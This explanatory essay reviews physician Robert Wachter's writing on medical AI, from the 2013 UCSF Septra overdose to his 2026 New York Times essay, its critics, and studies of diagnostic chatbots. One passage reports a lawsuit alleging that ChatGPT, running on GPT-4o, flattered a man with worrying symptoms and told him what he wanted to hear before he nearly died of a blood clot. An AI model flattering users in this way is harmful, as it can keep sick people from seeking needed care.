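# Robert Wachter's New York Times essays and online commentary on medical AI

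## Who is Robert Wachter, and how did a critic of hospital computers become an optimist about AI?

Robert Wachter is a physician who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and writes for the general public about how technology changes medical care. He publishes in the New York Times, in medical journals, on social media and in Pattern Recognition, a Substack newsletter he started in the summer of 2025. By 2026 he was one of the best-known American doctors arguing for wide use of artificial intelligence in medicine. In 2015 he had drawn attention for a book about how badly American hospitals were adapting to computers.

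His reputation inside medicine is older than either. In 1996 he coined the word "hospitalist" for a doctor who specialises in treating patients staying in hospital. According to his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), hospital medicine then became the fastest-growing specialty in modern medical history. He also worked on patient safety, the study of how medical care injures people and how to prevent it, and in 2004 he received the field's top American honour, the John M. Eisenberg Award. His safety work made him want computers in hospitals, and he told AHRQ PSNet, a federal website on patient safety, that he had waited 15 years for them. He said investigations of medical errors kept ending with someone saying computers would have helped.

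An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which hospitals and clinics keep patients' charts, orders and bills. In 2009 fewer than one in ten American hospitals had one. Congress, trying to stimulate an economy in recession, paid out about $30 billion in incentives, and a decade later more than nine in ten hospitals had one. *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) reports a conference talk in which Wachter told hospitalists that most industries go digital over 10 or 20 years, and that early adopters find the problems while there is still time to fix them. The federal incentives made hospitals switch too quickly for that.

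### The overdose

The central case of *The Digital Doctor* happened at Wachter's own institution. In July 2013 UCSF's children's hospital admitted a 16-year-old boy for a routine colonoscopy. He took Septra, a common antibiotic, because a genetic immune disorder made him prone to infection. That evening he was due one tablet but got 38.5, which Wachter rounds to 39.

The first mistake was a small one. A doctor entered the dose on a screen set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, thinking it was set to milligrams. The software multiplied the number by the patient's weight, so an order meant for one tablet became an order for 38.5. Wachter found this error unremarkable, since doctors make such errors on paper too, but he was shocked by how the order got through every step that followed.

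The software raised alerts, but the doctor and the pharmacist both ignored them. According to the book's chapter *The Pharmacist*, the pharmacist's job was to approve every medication order for the hospital's children before it could reach a nurse. A pharmacy robot then fetched the pills. Wachter argued in *How Information Technology Will Change Everything in Healthcare* (2015) that a human technician would have seen that the number of pills was absurd and refused. At the bedside, the nurse scanned the bar code, and the scanner confirmed that the pills matched the order. She unwrapped them one by one into a cup, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). Wachter later asked her what she had been thinking. He told The World in *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) that she said she had thought what a good kid the boy was to take them all, and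 then she began to cry. Hours after taking the pills, the boy had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Two weaknesses contributed to this chain of events. The first was alert fatigue. Doctors and pharmacists received tens of thousands of medication alerts a month, most of them false alarms, and the monitors in UCSF's five intensive care units produced more than 2.5 million alerts in one month. The second was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. The nurse had doubts but trusted the scanner. Better programming alone would not have removed either weakness.

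### What he objected to in 2015

Wachter condensed the book into an essay, which the New York Times published as *Why Health Care Tech Is Still So Bad* in March 2015. On his blog, in *My Op-Ed in Today's New York Times… and My New Book* (2015), he noted that the newspaper had chosen the title, which he called "slightly sensationalist". Low (2015) reprinted the essay as *Why Is the Transition to Electronic Medical Records Going So Badly?* The essay opens with a Phoenix-area hospital that advertised for doctors by promising, in bold type, that it had no electronic records. It then describes a patient who changed doctors because his old one had started typing throughout the appointment.

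Besides anecdotes, Wachter cited a study of more than a million medication errors reported between 2003 and 2010, of which 6 percent involved computerised prescribing. That figure is a share of reported errors, with no comparison to paper prescribing, so it cannot show that computers made prescribing more dangerous, and Wachter did not claim that it did. He told AHRQ PSNet that the true share was probably higher, because few people filing a report would blame the software for an error a colleague missed after seeing 57 other alerts that day.

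He attributed the problems more to institutions than to code. He had spent a day with Boeing's cockpit designers, who watch pilots in simulators for thousands of hours before settling on a design, and he found nothing comparable among companies selling EHRs. Those companies sold to executives, who wanted the software to handle billing, and doctors' notes got worse as a result. Doctors had once written them to tell colleagues what was wrong with the patient, but now they also had to satisfy insurers, regulators, lawyers and quality departments. Hospital leaders had treated the change as what the leadership scholar Ronald Heifetz calls a technical problem, which new tools can solve, when it was an adaptive problem, which requires people to change how they work. He thought the federal rules attached to the incentive money had begun sensibly but grown so detailed that they dictated how doctors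 should hand out leaflets.

### The productivity paradox

The 2015 essay also discusses the productivity paradox, the idea on which most of Wachter's later optimism rests. According to this idea, organisations become more efficient only years after adopting a new technology, because they must first reorganise their work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson named the paradox in 1993. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) illustrates it with James Watt's steam engine, which reached British industry in the 1780s but had no perceptible effect on the economy until the 1830s. Computers followed a similar course. American labour productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995, while businesses were buying many computers, and then by more than 2.5 percent a year. For a hospital in 2015, the paradox implied that computers would bring little efficiency at first but more in the long run.

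On 30 November 2023, a year to the day after the release of ChatGPT, Wachter and Brynjolfsson published *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Generative AI produces text or images on request; here the term mostly means large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked whether the usual delay would apply to generative AI, and gave several reasons to expect difficulty. Mistakes can kill people, privacy law restricts the sharing of data, a handful of companies control the EHR market, and researchers publish nearly two million scientific articles a year, which makes it hard to keep recommendations current.

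But they also argue that the new tools are easier to adopt. ChatGPT drew 100 million users in two months, partly because nobody needed training. It runs on computers and networks that hospitals already own, whereas EHRs required a large investment in hardware and changed how almost everyone worked. Outside developers can connect their products to EHRs more easily than before, and the EHR companies are adding their own AI to keep up. The models also improve quickly, and in earlier industries the length of the paradox depended largely on how fast the technology improved. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care* (Colliver, 2023), an interview about the article, Wachter adds that staff shortages make hospitals want the help and that their leaders are less naive than they were about what it takes to install software.

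The authors concluded that a path that might have taken decades could now take 5 to 10 years, and less for some digitally advanced organisations. They expected the first gains in paperwork, such as scheduling, billing and requests for insurers' approval, and in AI scribes, software that listens to a medical visit with the patient's permission and drafts the doctor's note. They expected gains in diagnosis to come later. Wachter told Colliver that the medical AI projects of the 1960s to the 1980s had failed largely because their developers began with diagnosis, the hardest problem.

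The evidence for this argument is historical analogy, and part of it measures adoption rather than productivity. ChatGPT reached a hundred million users in two months, but that doesn't show that hospitals will get more done. EHRs went from under 10 percent of hospitals to over 90 percent in a decade, yet Wachter and Brynjolfsson describe the evidence that they raised productivity as mixed. Patient portals even added work, because patients who could not get an appointment for months began messaging their doctors instead. The better part of the case is that hospitals have already gone through the disruption of moving from paper to screens and need not do it again. The forecast cannot be judged yet, because its 5-to-10-year window, counted from the article's date, runs from late 2028 to late 2033.

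Tejas Sathe wrote a letter in response to the article, agreeing with it and adding further points. JAMA did not accept the letter, and Sathe released it as a preprint.

### His own account of the change

Wachter dates his change of mind to his first session with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In early 2024 he called it a "Holy cow" moment on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care that Eric Widera and Alex Smith host. Smith pointed out that in 2019 Wachter had co-written a sceptical JAMA article about predictive models, programs that estimate, for example, a patient's chance of being readmitted. Wachter mostly stood by it. He said a doctor who already puts a risk at 20 to 30 percent gains little from learning that it is 22.7 percent. But he had not foreseen software that could take a detailed question about a particular patient and answer much as a specialist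 would.

He gave a similar explanation when his next book came out. He told the health care blog Health Populi that people could ask Google about a swollen leg, but not about an 82-year-old man with leukaemia, a fever, a swollen leg, a shadow on the chest X-ray and failing kidneys. Much of medicine consists of text and conversation, and earlier software could do little with either.

His other reason for optimism is the poor state of medicine itself. On GeriPal, he listed its mediocre quality, poor access and ruinous cost, and said that AI should be compared with that system rather than with perfection. He limited his optimism to the short and medium term. Asked about AI in general, he said he had no idea where it would lead in the long run but worried a lot about bad actors, misinformation, and mass unemployment leading to social unrest.

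*A Giant Leap*, published in February 2026, a month after a New York Times essay urging patients to let AI help them, expands these remarks into a book-length argument. Wachter had hesitated to write it because he expected any account of current AI to be out of date at once. He chose instead to ask what happens when increasingly capable but still imperfect machines enter a field where lives are at stake, a question that would last longer. In a talk summarised in the Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026), he argued that AI can take over clerical work, widen access to care and help doctors decide, but that seriously ill patients will still need a human guide. He compared AI in medicine to driverless cars, whose every crash makes news even if they crash less than people do. Health Populi praised the book as a milestone, but the reviewer disclosed that she had met Wachter on a European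 train decades earlier and had been "positively biased" ever since, so her verdict carries limited weight.

### How much of a sceptic was he?

Wachter already favoured hospital computers in 2015, which fits badly with the familiar story of a sceptic converted by ChatGPT. In his New York Times essay that year, he called the case for returning to paper "utterly unpersuasive" and wrote that care was already better and safer with computers than without them. He told AHRQ PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without an EHR, and that writing *The Digital Doctor* had left him "far, far more" optimistic than when he began.

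Some of Wachter's readers thought the book itself marked a change of mind. In the comments under his blog post, one congratulated him on a "175 degree turn", and a nurse accused him of having earlier promoted the systems he was now selling a book about. They may have exaggerated, but the complaint makes sense only if Wachter was known for favouring health technology before 2015.

Wachter's later hopes dated back to his time as a critic. In the 2015 article drawn partly from the book, he imagined a doctor facing the patient while a transcript of their conversation appeared on a monitor, and records that clinicians created mostly by speaking, which is close to an AI scribe. He also imagined software that suggests diagnoses. He told AHRQ PSNet that within ten years physicians might take part in routine care only where their contribution was worth the cost. He objected to how hospitals, vendors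 and regulators had introduced computers, and he thought the remedy was better design and reorganised work.

In 2015 Wachter could not say whether the future he described was a decade or a generation away, but by 2023 he was willing to estimate how long it would take. His view of what AI should do also changed. In 2023 he told Colliver that the stakes in diagnosis were too high for AI to replace physicians, and expected it only to suggest possibilities. By February 2026 he was asking Health Populi's readers why a patient should have to see a doctor for a prescription if AI could correctly diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary tract infection.

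Wachter's standard of proof has also shifted, or at least its emphasis has. In *The Digital Doctor* he wanted aviation-style field-testing to become a routine part of hospital automation, whereas in *A Giant Leap* he first asks whether AI improves on existing care. A system can improve on existing care and still be dangerous in particular places. By his own reckoning, UCSF's computers were better than paper in 2013, the year of the overdose. He still recognizes this danger, and said on GeriPal that relying on a doctor to check an AI's output, known as having a human in the loop, is "inherently flawed" because people stop paying attention to a machine that is usually right.

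## What did his January 2026 New York Times essay argue, and does the argument hold?

On 19 January 2026, two weeks before *A Giant Leap* came out, the New York Times published Wachter's essay "Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life". Its summary line, as listed in KFF Health News' *Viewpoints*, was that AI isn't perfect but doesn't have to be to improve medicine. Two weeks later, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast devoted to ridiculing claims about AI, covered the essay in the episode *A Bad Case of Hype-itis* (2026). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, read the essay aloud almost in full and objected as they went. They are hostile readers, but most of their objections respond to a particular sentence.

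### The argument and what it needs

The essay's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. American health care fails too many patients, costs too much and frustrates nearly everyone who deals with it.
2. The fair test of an AI tool is whether care with it is better than care without it. Demanding near-perfection sets a higher bar than doctors set for themselves.
3. AI already passes this test in some uses and will soon pass it in others.
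4. Heavy restriction, encouraged by publicity for rare disasters, would keep patients from the benefit.

Wachter concludes that medicine should adopt AI now, starting with the less dangerous uses. He says regulators should scrutinize most closely the uses where a mistake could be catastrophic or no clinician is checking.

He ends the essay with a saying that sums up the second premise: "Don't compare me to the Almighty; compare me to the alternative." This rule for making decisions is hard to fault. A hospital would be wrong to refuse a drug because of its side effects without asking what happened to untreated patients. But if we accept the rule, the argument depends entirely on the third premise, which is a factual claim. Supporting it requires measuring how often doctors err alone and with AI, on the same patients or on randomly assigned groups.

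Whether AI reduces diagnostic errors depends on how its advice changes doctors' decisions, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose doctors get 10 diagnoses in 100 wrong, and an AI's advice corrects four of them. The doctors were right about the other 90 patients, but sometimes the advice will lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis. If that happens four times, the gain disappears, and if it happens six times, 12 patients get a wrong diagnosis instead of 10. Let *e* be the doctors' error rate, *c* the share of their errors that the AI corrects, and *m* the share of their correct diagnoses that it turns into errors. Then AI reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *m*. The better the doctors are, the smaller *m* has to be. The severity of the errors also matters, since missing meningitis is worse than missing a migraine.

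Wachter wants frameworks for "apples to apples" comparisons between what doctors do today and what they could do with AI. Yet the only research his essay mentions that compares machines with people is about cars. The essay leaves out studies comparing doctors, AI and the two together, some of which he had brought up with Smith a few weeks earlier in *AI and Healthcare*, a GeriPal episode recorded in late 2025.

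Hanna doubted that anyone could make the comparison fairly, because the usual tests of medical chatbots are few and often come from the companies selling them. Bender added that a company can change its product after a hospital has tested it. Both points are good reasons for independent and repeated testing, though neither is a reason to avoid the comparison.

In 2024 JAMA convened a summit on medical AI, and its report a year later found that hospitals were adopting tools faster than anyone was testing them. The Food and Drug Administration regulates only some of these tools and often doesn't require their makers to show that they work in practice, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. Medical Economics' *JAMA: Medicine is flying blind on AI* says the report found little evidence that the algorithms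 improve outcomes. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), Wachter called the spread of AI "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine", though much of it is happening without a control group.

### Curbside consults

The essay opens with the curbside consult, an informal request to a colleague for advice about a patient. For 35 years Wachter tracked down a couple of colleagues for such advice each morning on his rounds. He now gets far more of it from ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. He finds the advice "virtually always useful", but concedes that it has less nuance than his favourite kidney specialist would offer and is occasionally plain wrong, so he reviews it before acting. Wilkes, in *The Irreplaceability of Experience and Reflection*, read him as asking for AI to get the same leeway that doctors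 give one another.

Hanna objected that a haematologist who gives wild advice is a known person who can answer for it, and a chatbot is not. The essay allows the reply that Wachter decides what to do with the advice, so he is responsible for the result, as he would be after a chat in the cafeteria. But that puts the whole burden on the doctor. Wachter told Health Populi that Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, had asked him whether this was fair. An AI may be right 20 times in a row and then go badly wrong, and the doctor who had learned to trust it gets sued. On Smith's podcast, Wachter said he expected the malpractice system to "sort itself out", with patients suing the hospital or the software company instead. That is a prediction about courts and insurers, and a doctor who relies on a chatbot today cannot count on it.

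Automation bias is a harder problem for him. Bender pointed out that a doctor reviewing an answer may never notice what the tool left out. A listener mocked the idea that people can ask about things they don't know and still be sure of recognising a wrong answer. The joke is a little unfair, because an experienced doctor can often check a diagnosis he would not have thought of, and OpenEvidence lists its references. Wachter says he opens one "periodically". But in the essay he presents his careful review as the safeguard and leaves out his own warning that people stop checking a machine that is usually right.

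### Robotaxis and therapy chatbots

Wachter then argues that people pay too much attention to rare bad outcomes from new technology. He writes that research shows driverless cars are safer than human drivers, yet a single serious robotaxi accident becomes a reason to take them off the road. Bender and Hanna called the premise false. Hanna said that miles driven were not enough for a fair comparison, that some companies' cars were doing very badly, and that other companies had too little data.

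"False" is too strong, at least for Waymo, the largest American service. Its published safety studies found that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But those studies come from the company itself, and Hanna's caution still applies to "driverless cars" in general, because other companies' cars may be worse.

The robotaxi has two weaknesses as an analogy for medicine. It drives alone, whereas most of the essay defends AI supervised by a doctor. Its safety is also much easier to measure, because everyone agrees what a mile and an injury crash are, and companies must report crashes to a federal agency. A missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for years or forever.

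Wachter applies the same reasoning to mental-health chatbots. A handful of tragic cases made national news, and several states restricted the tools. He calls the cases troubling and says guardrails are necessary, but adds that millions of people can now get counselling from a bot when a human therapist is unavailable or too expensive. On GeriPal he said a therapist in San Francisco charges $300 or $400 an hour, if you can find one. Bender denied that the bots provide counselling at all, and Hanna thought there were many more cases than those publicised.

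The number of users shows how many people have access to a chatbot, but not whether it helps them. By Wachter's standard, a bot need only be better than nothing for someone who would otherwise get no therapy, but the tragic cases suggest that it is worse for some users. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow both users and similar people without a bot, and count recoveries as well as disasters. Wachter also gives the publicity some credit. When Smith mentioned that ChatGPT had refused to diagnose a patient for him, Wachter suggested that AI companies had grown careful because one bad answer to a suicidal teenager could bring a lawsuit and a front-page story.

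### AI scribes

His case for AI scribes has a firmer basis, because he can compare the new system with his own hospital's old one. Roughly 70 percent of UCSF's physicians now use the scribes, according to Medical Economics' *Are AI scribes the first tech physicians actually like?* (2026). AI also summarises charts, which helps because one patient in five has a record longer than *Moby-Dick*. Wachter writes that neither tool is flawless, but that they can outperform a system that used doctors as "glorified data entry clerks". UCSF used to hire about a hundred human scribes for its busiest clinics, at $30 an hour. Wachter told Smith and his co-host that AI had replaced all of them, doing a job "probably as good" for a fraction of the cost.

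These facts show that doctors like the scribes and that the scribes save money, but not how accurate the notes are. Slides from the National Academies cite a study of six AI scribes, all of which made errors. Some errors were omissions, which a hurried doctor easily misses. The slides describe a doctor who takes five seconds between patients to sign a note that lacks a symptom. The next AI tool to summarise the chart then treats the faulty note as confirmed history. An April podcast from Medical Economics (2026) discussed a finding of a 70 percent error rate and what Wachter calls the "50th note problem", presumably that a doctor's attention fades after dozens of notes that needed no correction. Wachter's standard requires comparing the 70 percent figure with the error rate of notes that doctors type themselves late in the evening.

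Bender's objection here was about consent. The essay says the scribes listen "with the patient's permission", but a doctor at another university hospital had told her that patients there agreed without learning where the recording went, how long it was kept or whether a company would train AI on it. He also described interpreters who could not tell whether to translate when doctors began dictating to the software in the middle of a visit. This is one doctor's account of one hospital, and Wachter himself says later in the essay that patients must be fully informed about how developers intend to use their data. But the interpreters' confusion weakens Wachter's description of a tool that simply listens in the background.

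Hanna added that many nurses oppose automated charting. They fear that managers will use it for surveillance, and they regard writing the chart as part of care, because that is when a nurse notices that a patient has changed. Wachter's phrase about data entry leaves this out. He has since addressed it on the Medical Economics podcast, where he discussed what doctors lose mentally when they stop writing their own notes.

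### "Walk before you run"

Wachter advises hospitals to begin with paperwork before putting all their energy into diagnosis and treatment. Bender saw a contradiction, since the essay opens with Wachter asking AI about diagnosis and treatment. His wording leaves some room for this use, because an experienced doctor asking a chatbot for a second opinion takes less risk than a hospital installing diagnostic software for everyone. In Medical Economics' *The AI tool physicians actually love* (2026), he again named scribes as the right place to start.

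The problem with Wachter's recommendation to start with paperwork is that many doctors, including trainees with far less experience than he has, were already using AI for clinical questions when he made it. He first heard of OpenEvidence from his daughter and son-in-law, residents in his own training programme, who told him it was all anyone there used. Hanna cited a survey in which about 45 percent of physicians consulted it. Wachter gives no advice in the essay on how to supervise doctors who use AI this way.

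He then imagines a young woman who sees her doctor about vision problems and numbness. A scribe records the visit, a diagnostic AI suggests multiple sclerosis, and another AI recommends a treatment. The doctor confirms the plan and has more time to comfort her and answer her questions. Wachter says from experience that this world is "within reach". Bender thought the scenario reduced the doctor to an interface between patient and machine. Hanna worried about people whose complaints doctors already tend to dismiss, such as those with long COVID, because a machine's authority might now reinforce the doctor's.

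The example also depends on three systems working in sequence. If each were right 95 times in 100 and they failed independently, all three would be right only about 86 times in 100. Their failures would often be linked, because a symptom missing from the scribe's note would also be missing from the information used for the diagnosis. The scenario therefore works only if the doctor uses the time she saves to check the systems' output as well as to comfort the patient.

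### What he would regulate

Wachter ends the essay by asking for "sensible regulations" on AI that patients use directly for diagnosis or psychotherapy, contrary to Bender's remark that he did not seem to want regulation of mental-health tools. He also wants close vetting of autonomous AI, which diagnoses or treats without a clinician checking each decision, and of AI inside CT scanners, insulin pumps and surgical robots, where a mistake can be catastrophic and a doctor has little chance to catch it. Hanna replied that autonomous medical AI should not exist, however accurate it is. Wachter had gone somewhat further on GeriPal, saying that tools for patients would probably need either a version of the Hippocratic oath or rules that hold them accountable.

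The lightest rules would then apply to AI that advises doctors, including the chatbots Wachter consults himself, because a doctor can catch the mistakes. If doctors check badly, as he says people do, many tools that he would leave lightly regulated belong in the stricter group. The essay's line between strict and light regulation therefore depends on whether a doctor's review makes an AI's decisions better or worse, which experiments can test.

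Medical AI tools also need testing, and in September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that left most of that work to individual hospitals. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen and his colleagues called the recommendations a good start but wanted changes to ease the burden, particularly on small hospital systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). Wachter says UCSF now chooses its tools far more carefully than it did ten years ago. A small hospital may buy the same AI scribe but have nobody to monitor it, and could get worse results.

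### Who profits, and which alternative?

Sariahmed and Shi (2026), two physicians who treat mostly poor patients, attacked the essay on different grounds in *The Last Thing US Healthcare Needs Is an AI Takeover*, published in The Nation in June 2026. They agreed that American medicine is in crisis but denied that AI addresses the causes. Their patients are losing Medicaid, their jobs and their homes, and hospitals are closing. The two physicians fear that enthusiasm for AI will distract doctors from these problems while technology companies gain control over doctors' work. They also expect AI products to get worse once hospitals depend on them, as larger firms buy the small ones that still listen to doctors.

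Wachter partly answers this when he writes that AI will not fix everything but is already fixing some things, and a scribe can be worth having even if it does nothing about evictions. The deeper disagreement is over what "the alternative" means. Wachter compares AI with the care patients will otherwise get tomorrow. Sariahmed and Shi, like Bender, compare it with what the same money and effort could achieve in a reformed system. His comparison is the right one for a doctor deciding whether to use a scribe this week, while theirs matters more to a legislature deciding what to fund. Neither side offers evidence on whether adopting AI makes reform less likely.

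Wachter's own remarks support part of the critics' case about money. Sariahmed and Shi prefer to call AI "labor-replacing" rather than "labor-saving", and UCSF's hundred human scribes are gone. Wachter also expects its billing department of a thousand to need many fewer people. He explained on GeriPal that OpenEvidence is free to doctors because it carries advertising, and he called the prospect of sponsored results inside a hospital's records "creepy". It is also unclear whether AI will lower the "absurdly high prices" he complains of. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues argued in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) that the way American medicine evaluates, regulates and pays for AI is likely to raise the total cost of care.

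Sariahmed and Shi also warn against "thought leaders who stand to personally benefit" from AI. Wachter is the only AI advocate among doctors whom they criticise by name. They name no financial ties, but he has some. For a 2026 Society of Hospital Medicine course, he disclosed that he advises two companies, Commure and Curai Health, but did not state any sums. Commure makes health care software. Curai sells online primary care in which a clinician reviews each case and makes all the decisions, according to Curai Health's *AI-powered primary care real clinicians*.

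He also sits on the board of governors of a malpractice insurer, according to The Doctors Company's *How Will AI in Healthcare Impact Industry Careers?* (2025). He mentioned that seat on GeriPal while discussing who gets sued when AI fails. The speakers' agency Leigh Bureau takes bookings for him. An older, undated slide in Wachter's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists another board seat, at Accuity Medical, along with several advisory roles, speaking fees from companies including Nuance and GE, and an investment in the company Smart Patients. Many of these ties may have ended since. He says he has no relationship with OpenEvidence, the product he praises most.

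His tie to Curai is the most relevant to his writing, because he argues that AI should take over part of primary care. Readers of an essay urging them to stop worrying would reasonably want to know about it. The tie does not make him wrong, and he has argued for letting AI handle some problems without a doctor, which goes beyond what Curai sells.

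## Should patients ask chatbots for medical advice, and when could AI treat them without a doctor?

The January essay dealt mostly with AI that doctors use, but many patients were already consulting chatbots. OpenAI reported that month that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, according to Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 32 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician, so a chatbot's answer can affect whether a sick person seeks care.

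### A hundred facts and a blank box

Wachter prefers chatbots to a Google search because a chatbot can take in a whole story, as in his example of the 82-year-old man with leukaemia. But a doctor had already chosen which details to include in that story. Wachter told Health Populi that doctors learn to reduce a hundred facts about a patient to the few that matter. A blank chat box leaves patients to make that selection themselves, and although they may have the same hundred facts, they have no reason to know that one old illness or one medication is important and five of their symptoms are not.

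His example is a headache. Before naming migraine or meningitis, a doctor asks whether the patient has a fever, whether his neck hurts and whether bright light hurts his eyes. Light can bother people with either condition, so a patient who types only that he has a bad headache and can't stand the light could have either. Migraine does not normally cause a fever, and a fever with a stiff neck is a reason to go straight to an emergency room. The patient may have both symptoms but not mention them because he doesn't connect a sore neck with his headache.

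*CARE-Bench*, a test of how well chatbots advise patients on where to seek care, includes a similar case. Someone says they feel dizzy but gives few details, and the chatbot's long reply mixes home remedies, warnings about when to get urgent help and a request for more information. According to *CARE-Bench*, it may be better to ask for the missing facts and add a brief safety warning.

Wachter was therefore reluctant to strongly recommend general chatbots to patients. He changed his advice in the summer of 2026, after trying ChatGPT Health, a product that can read a user's medical records. OpenAI had announced it in early January, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. In his newsletter post *ChatGPT Health*, Wachter explains his earlier worries that a chatbot without these records could not tell a sore throat in a healthy person from one in someone with a weak immune system, and that chatbots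 failed to question people as a doctor would. He concluded that the new product had addressed both concerns "nicely".

He imported his own UCSF records into a chatbot and asked whether he was taking the right dose of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. The answer drew on years of test results and on guidelines published that month. He then asked a harder question, whether he should take a daily aspirin to prevent clots after a recent, brief neurological event. The chatbot found reasons for caution in his records, including a small bleed inside his skull after a fall in 2023 and a slightly low platelet count. Its recommendation was close to what two expert physicians had told him.

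These tests address only the first worry. The records supplied facts that a patient might forget, but Wachter, who has practiced medicine for 40 years, wrote the questions. He describes no test in which the chatbot had to question a layperson about a new symptom. He discloses that OpenAI has expressed possible interest in supporting a documentary based on his book.

ChatGPT Health did worse when researchers gave it 60 written cases. It failed on 35 percent of the non-urgent cases and 48 percent of the emergencies but did better on cases of intermediate urgency, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates also depend on how researchers pose the questions, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Even so, failing on nearly half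 of emergencies is alarming in a product that people use to decide whether to get help.

Wachter does not want anyone to rely on a chatbot in an emergency. His post ends by telling readers with new chest pain, new shortness of breath or weakness on one side of the body to put down the phone and get help at once. This is sound advice, but patients have to recognise an emergency to follow it, and many consult a chatbot to find out whether they are having one.

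Patients have reported both benefit and harm from ChatGPT's medical advice. A woman named Crystal told Michigan Public that she might not have reached the emergency room in time without ChatGPT's insistent advice to go. Doctors eventually found a rare autoimmune disorder that can cause bleeding. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, is suing OpenAI. Over more than a year, he told ChatGPT about groin pain, a numb thigh and dizziness. It recommended that he spend much of his time reclining and told him, "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." In July 2025, he nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs.

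Wachter doubts that reclining caused the clot. He thinks the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, was telling an emotionally invested man what he wanted to hear, which he considers a different failure from a wrong diagnosis. He says newer models flatter users much less. The distinction may help OpenAI fix the problem, but either failure is equally dangerous for a patient who stays home because of it.

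### Can AI draw out a patient's story?

Wachter's main evidence that patients leave out important facts is an Oxford trial that Bean and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Language models were much worse at diagnosing written cases when laypeople wrote the prompts than when the same models received the complete cases. According to Wachter, GPT-4o gave wrong diagnoses and wrong advice about where to seek care in about two-thirds of cases, often because people's messages omitted or distorted key facts.

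Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who advised President Biden, and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler called it "just a bad study" in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a reply that Wachter published in his newsletter. They objected that the participants were not ill. Each read about someone else's symptoms and relayed them to the chatbot. They argued that someone having the worst headache of their life would not type "bad headache", as a participant reading about one might.

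They are right that the trial did not test patients describing their own illness. But as Wachter pointed out, patients can feel a symptom without knowing whether it is important. People also often describe someone else's symptoms, as when a parent asks about a feverish child.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite two studies as contradicting the Oxford result. The first, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested AMIE, Google's experimental system for conversations with patients, on 159 case scenarios. Expert physicians rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. They approved of how AMIE drew out the main complaint in 97 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the doctors. For medication history, the figures were 68 and 45 percent.

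But the patients in this study were actors, so they too were relaying someone else's case. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the study's preprint, describes them as medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who, unlike many patients, would know that a stiff neck matters. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's objection to the Oxford trial therefore applies to their own evidence. Wachter writes in his post that AMIE was superior to human clinicians, but he doesn't mention that the patients were actors.

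The 20 doctors in the AMIE study also had to interview patients by typing, which is not how they normally work. Google has since compared AMIE with doctors over video. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient actors rated the two equally good at listening (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) but still rated AMIE higher at assessing their condition (0.91 to 0.81).

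The second study, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), examined 461 visits by real patients to a virtual urgent care clinic at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, in June and July 2024. Patients answered about 25 questions from an AI system and then saw a doctor by video. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 percent of visits and the doctors' in 67 percent. They rated 2.8 percent of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6 percent of the doctors'.

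Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the doctors did worse even with access to the AI's advice. But the doctors had to scroll down to see it, and nobody knows how many did, so the study cannot show how well a doctor performs after reading such advice.

The study has other weaknesses. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, the company that developed the system, paid for the study, and its employees helped judge the cases. The sample included only kinds of symptoms on which the AI had already proved accurate. It also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI was not confident enough to give full advice. The system combined prediction models trained on health records with rules based on guidelines, and was not a chatbot like ChatGPT.

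One finding by Zeltzer and colleagues supports Wachter on whether AI can draw out a patient's story. The doctors did better than the AI when patients' accounts changed between the questionnaire and the video call, for instance when someone disclosed a recent Covid infection only later. They list this among the main reasons reviewers preferred a doctor's decision.

A newer study tested a language model with real patients instead of actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, interview 100 patients of a Boston clinic by text chat before urgent care appointments between April and November 2025. Eight weeks after the appointments, researchers checked the charts of the 98 patients who had kept them. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent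 of cases, and its first choice was right in 56 percent. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one, though one supervisor had to correct AMIE when it placed a patient's past operation in the future.

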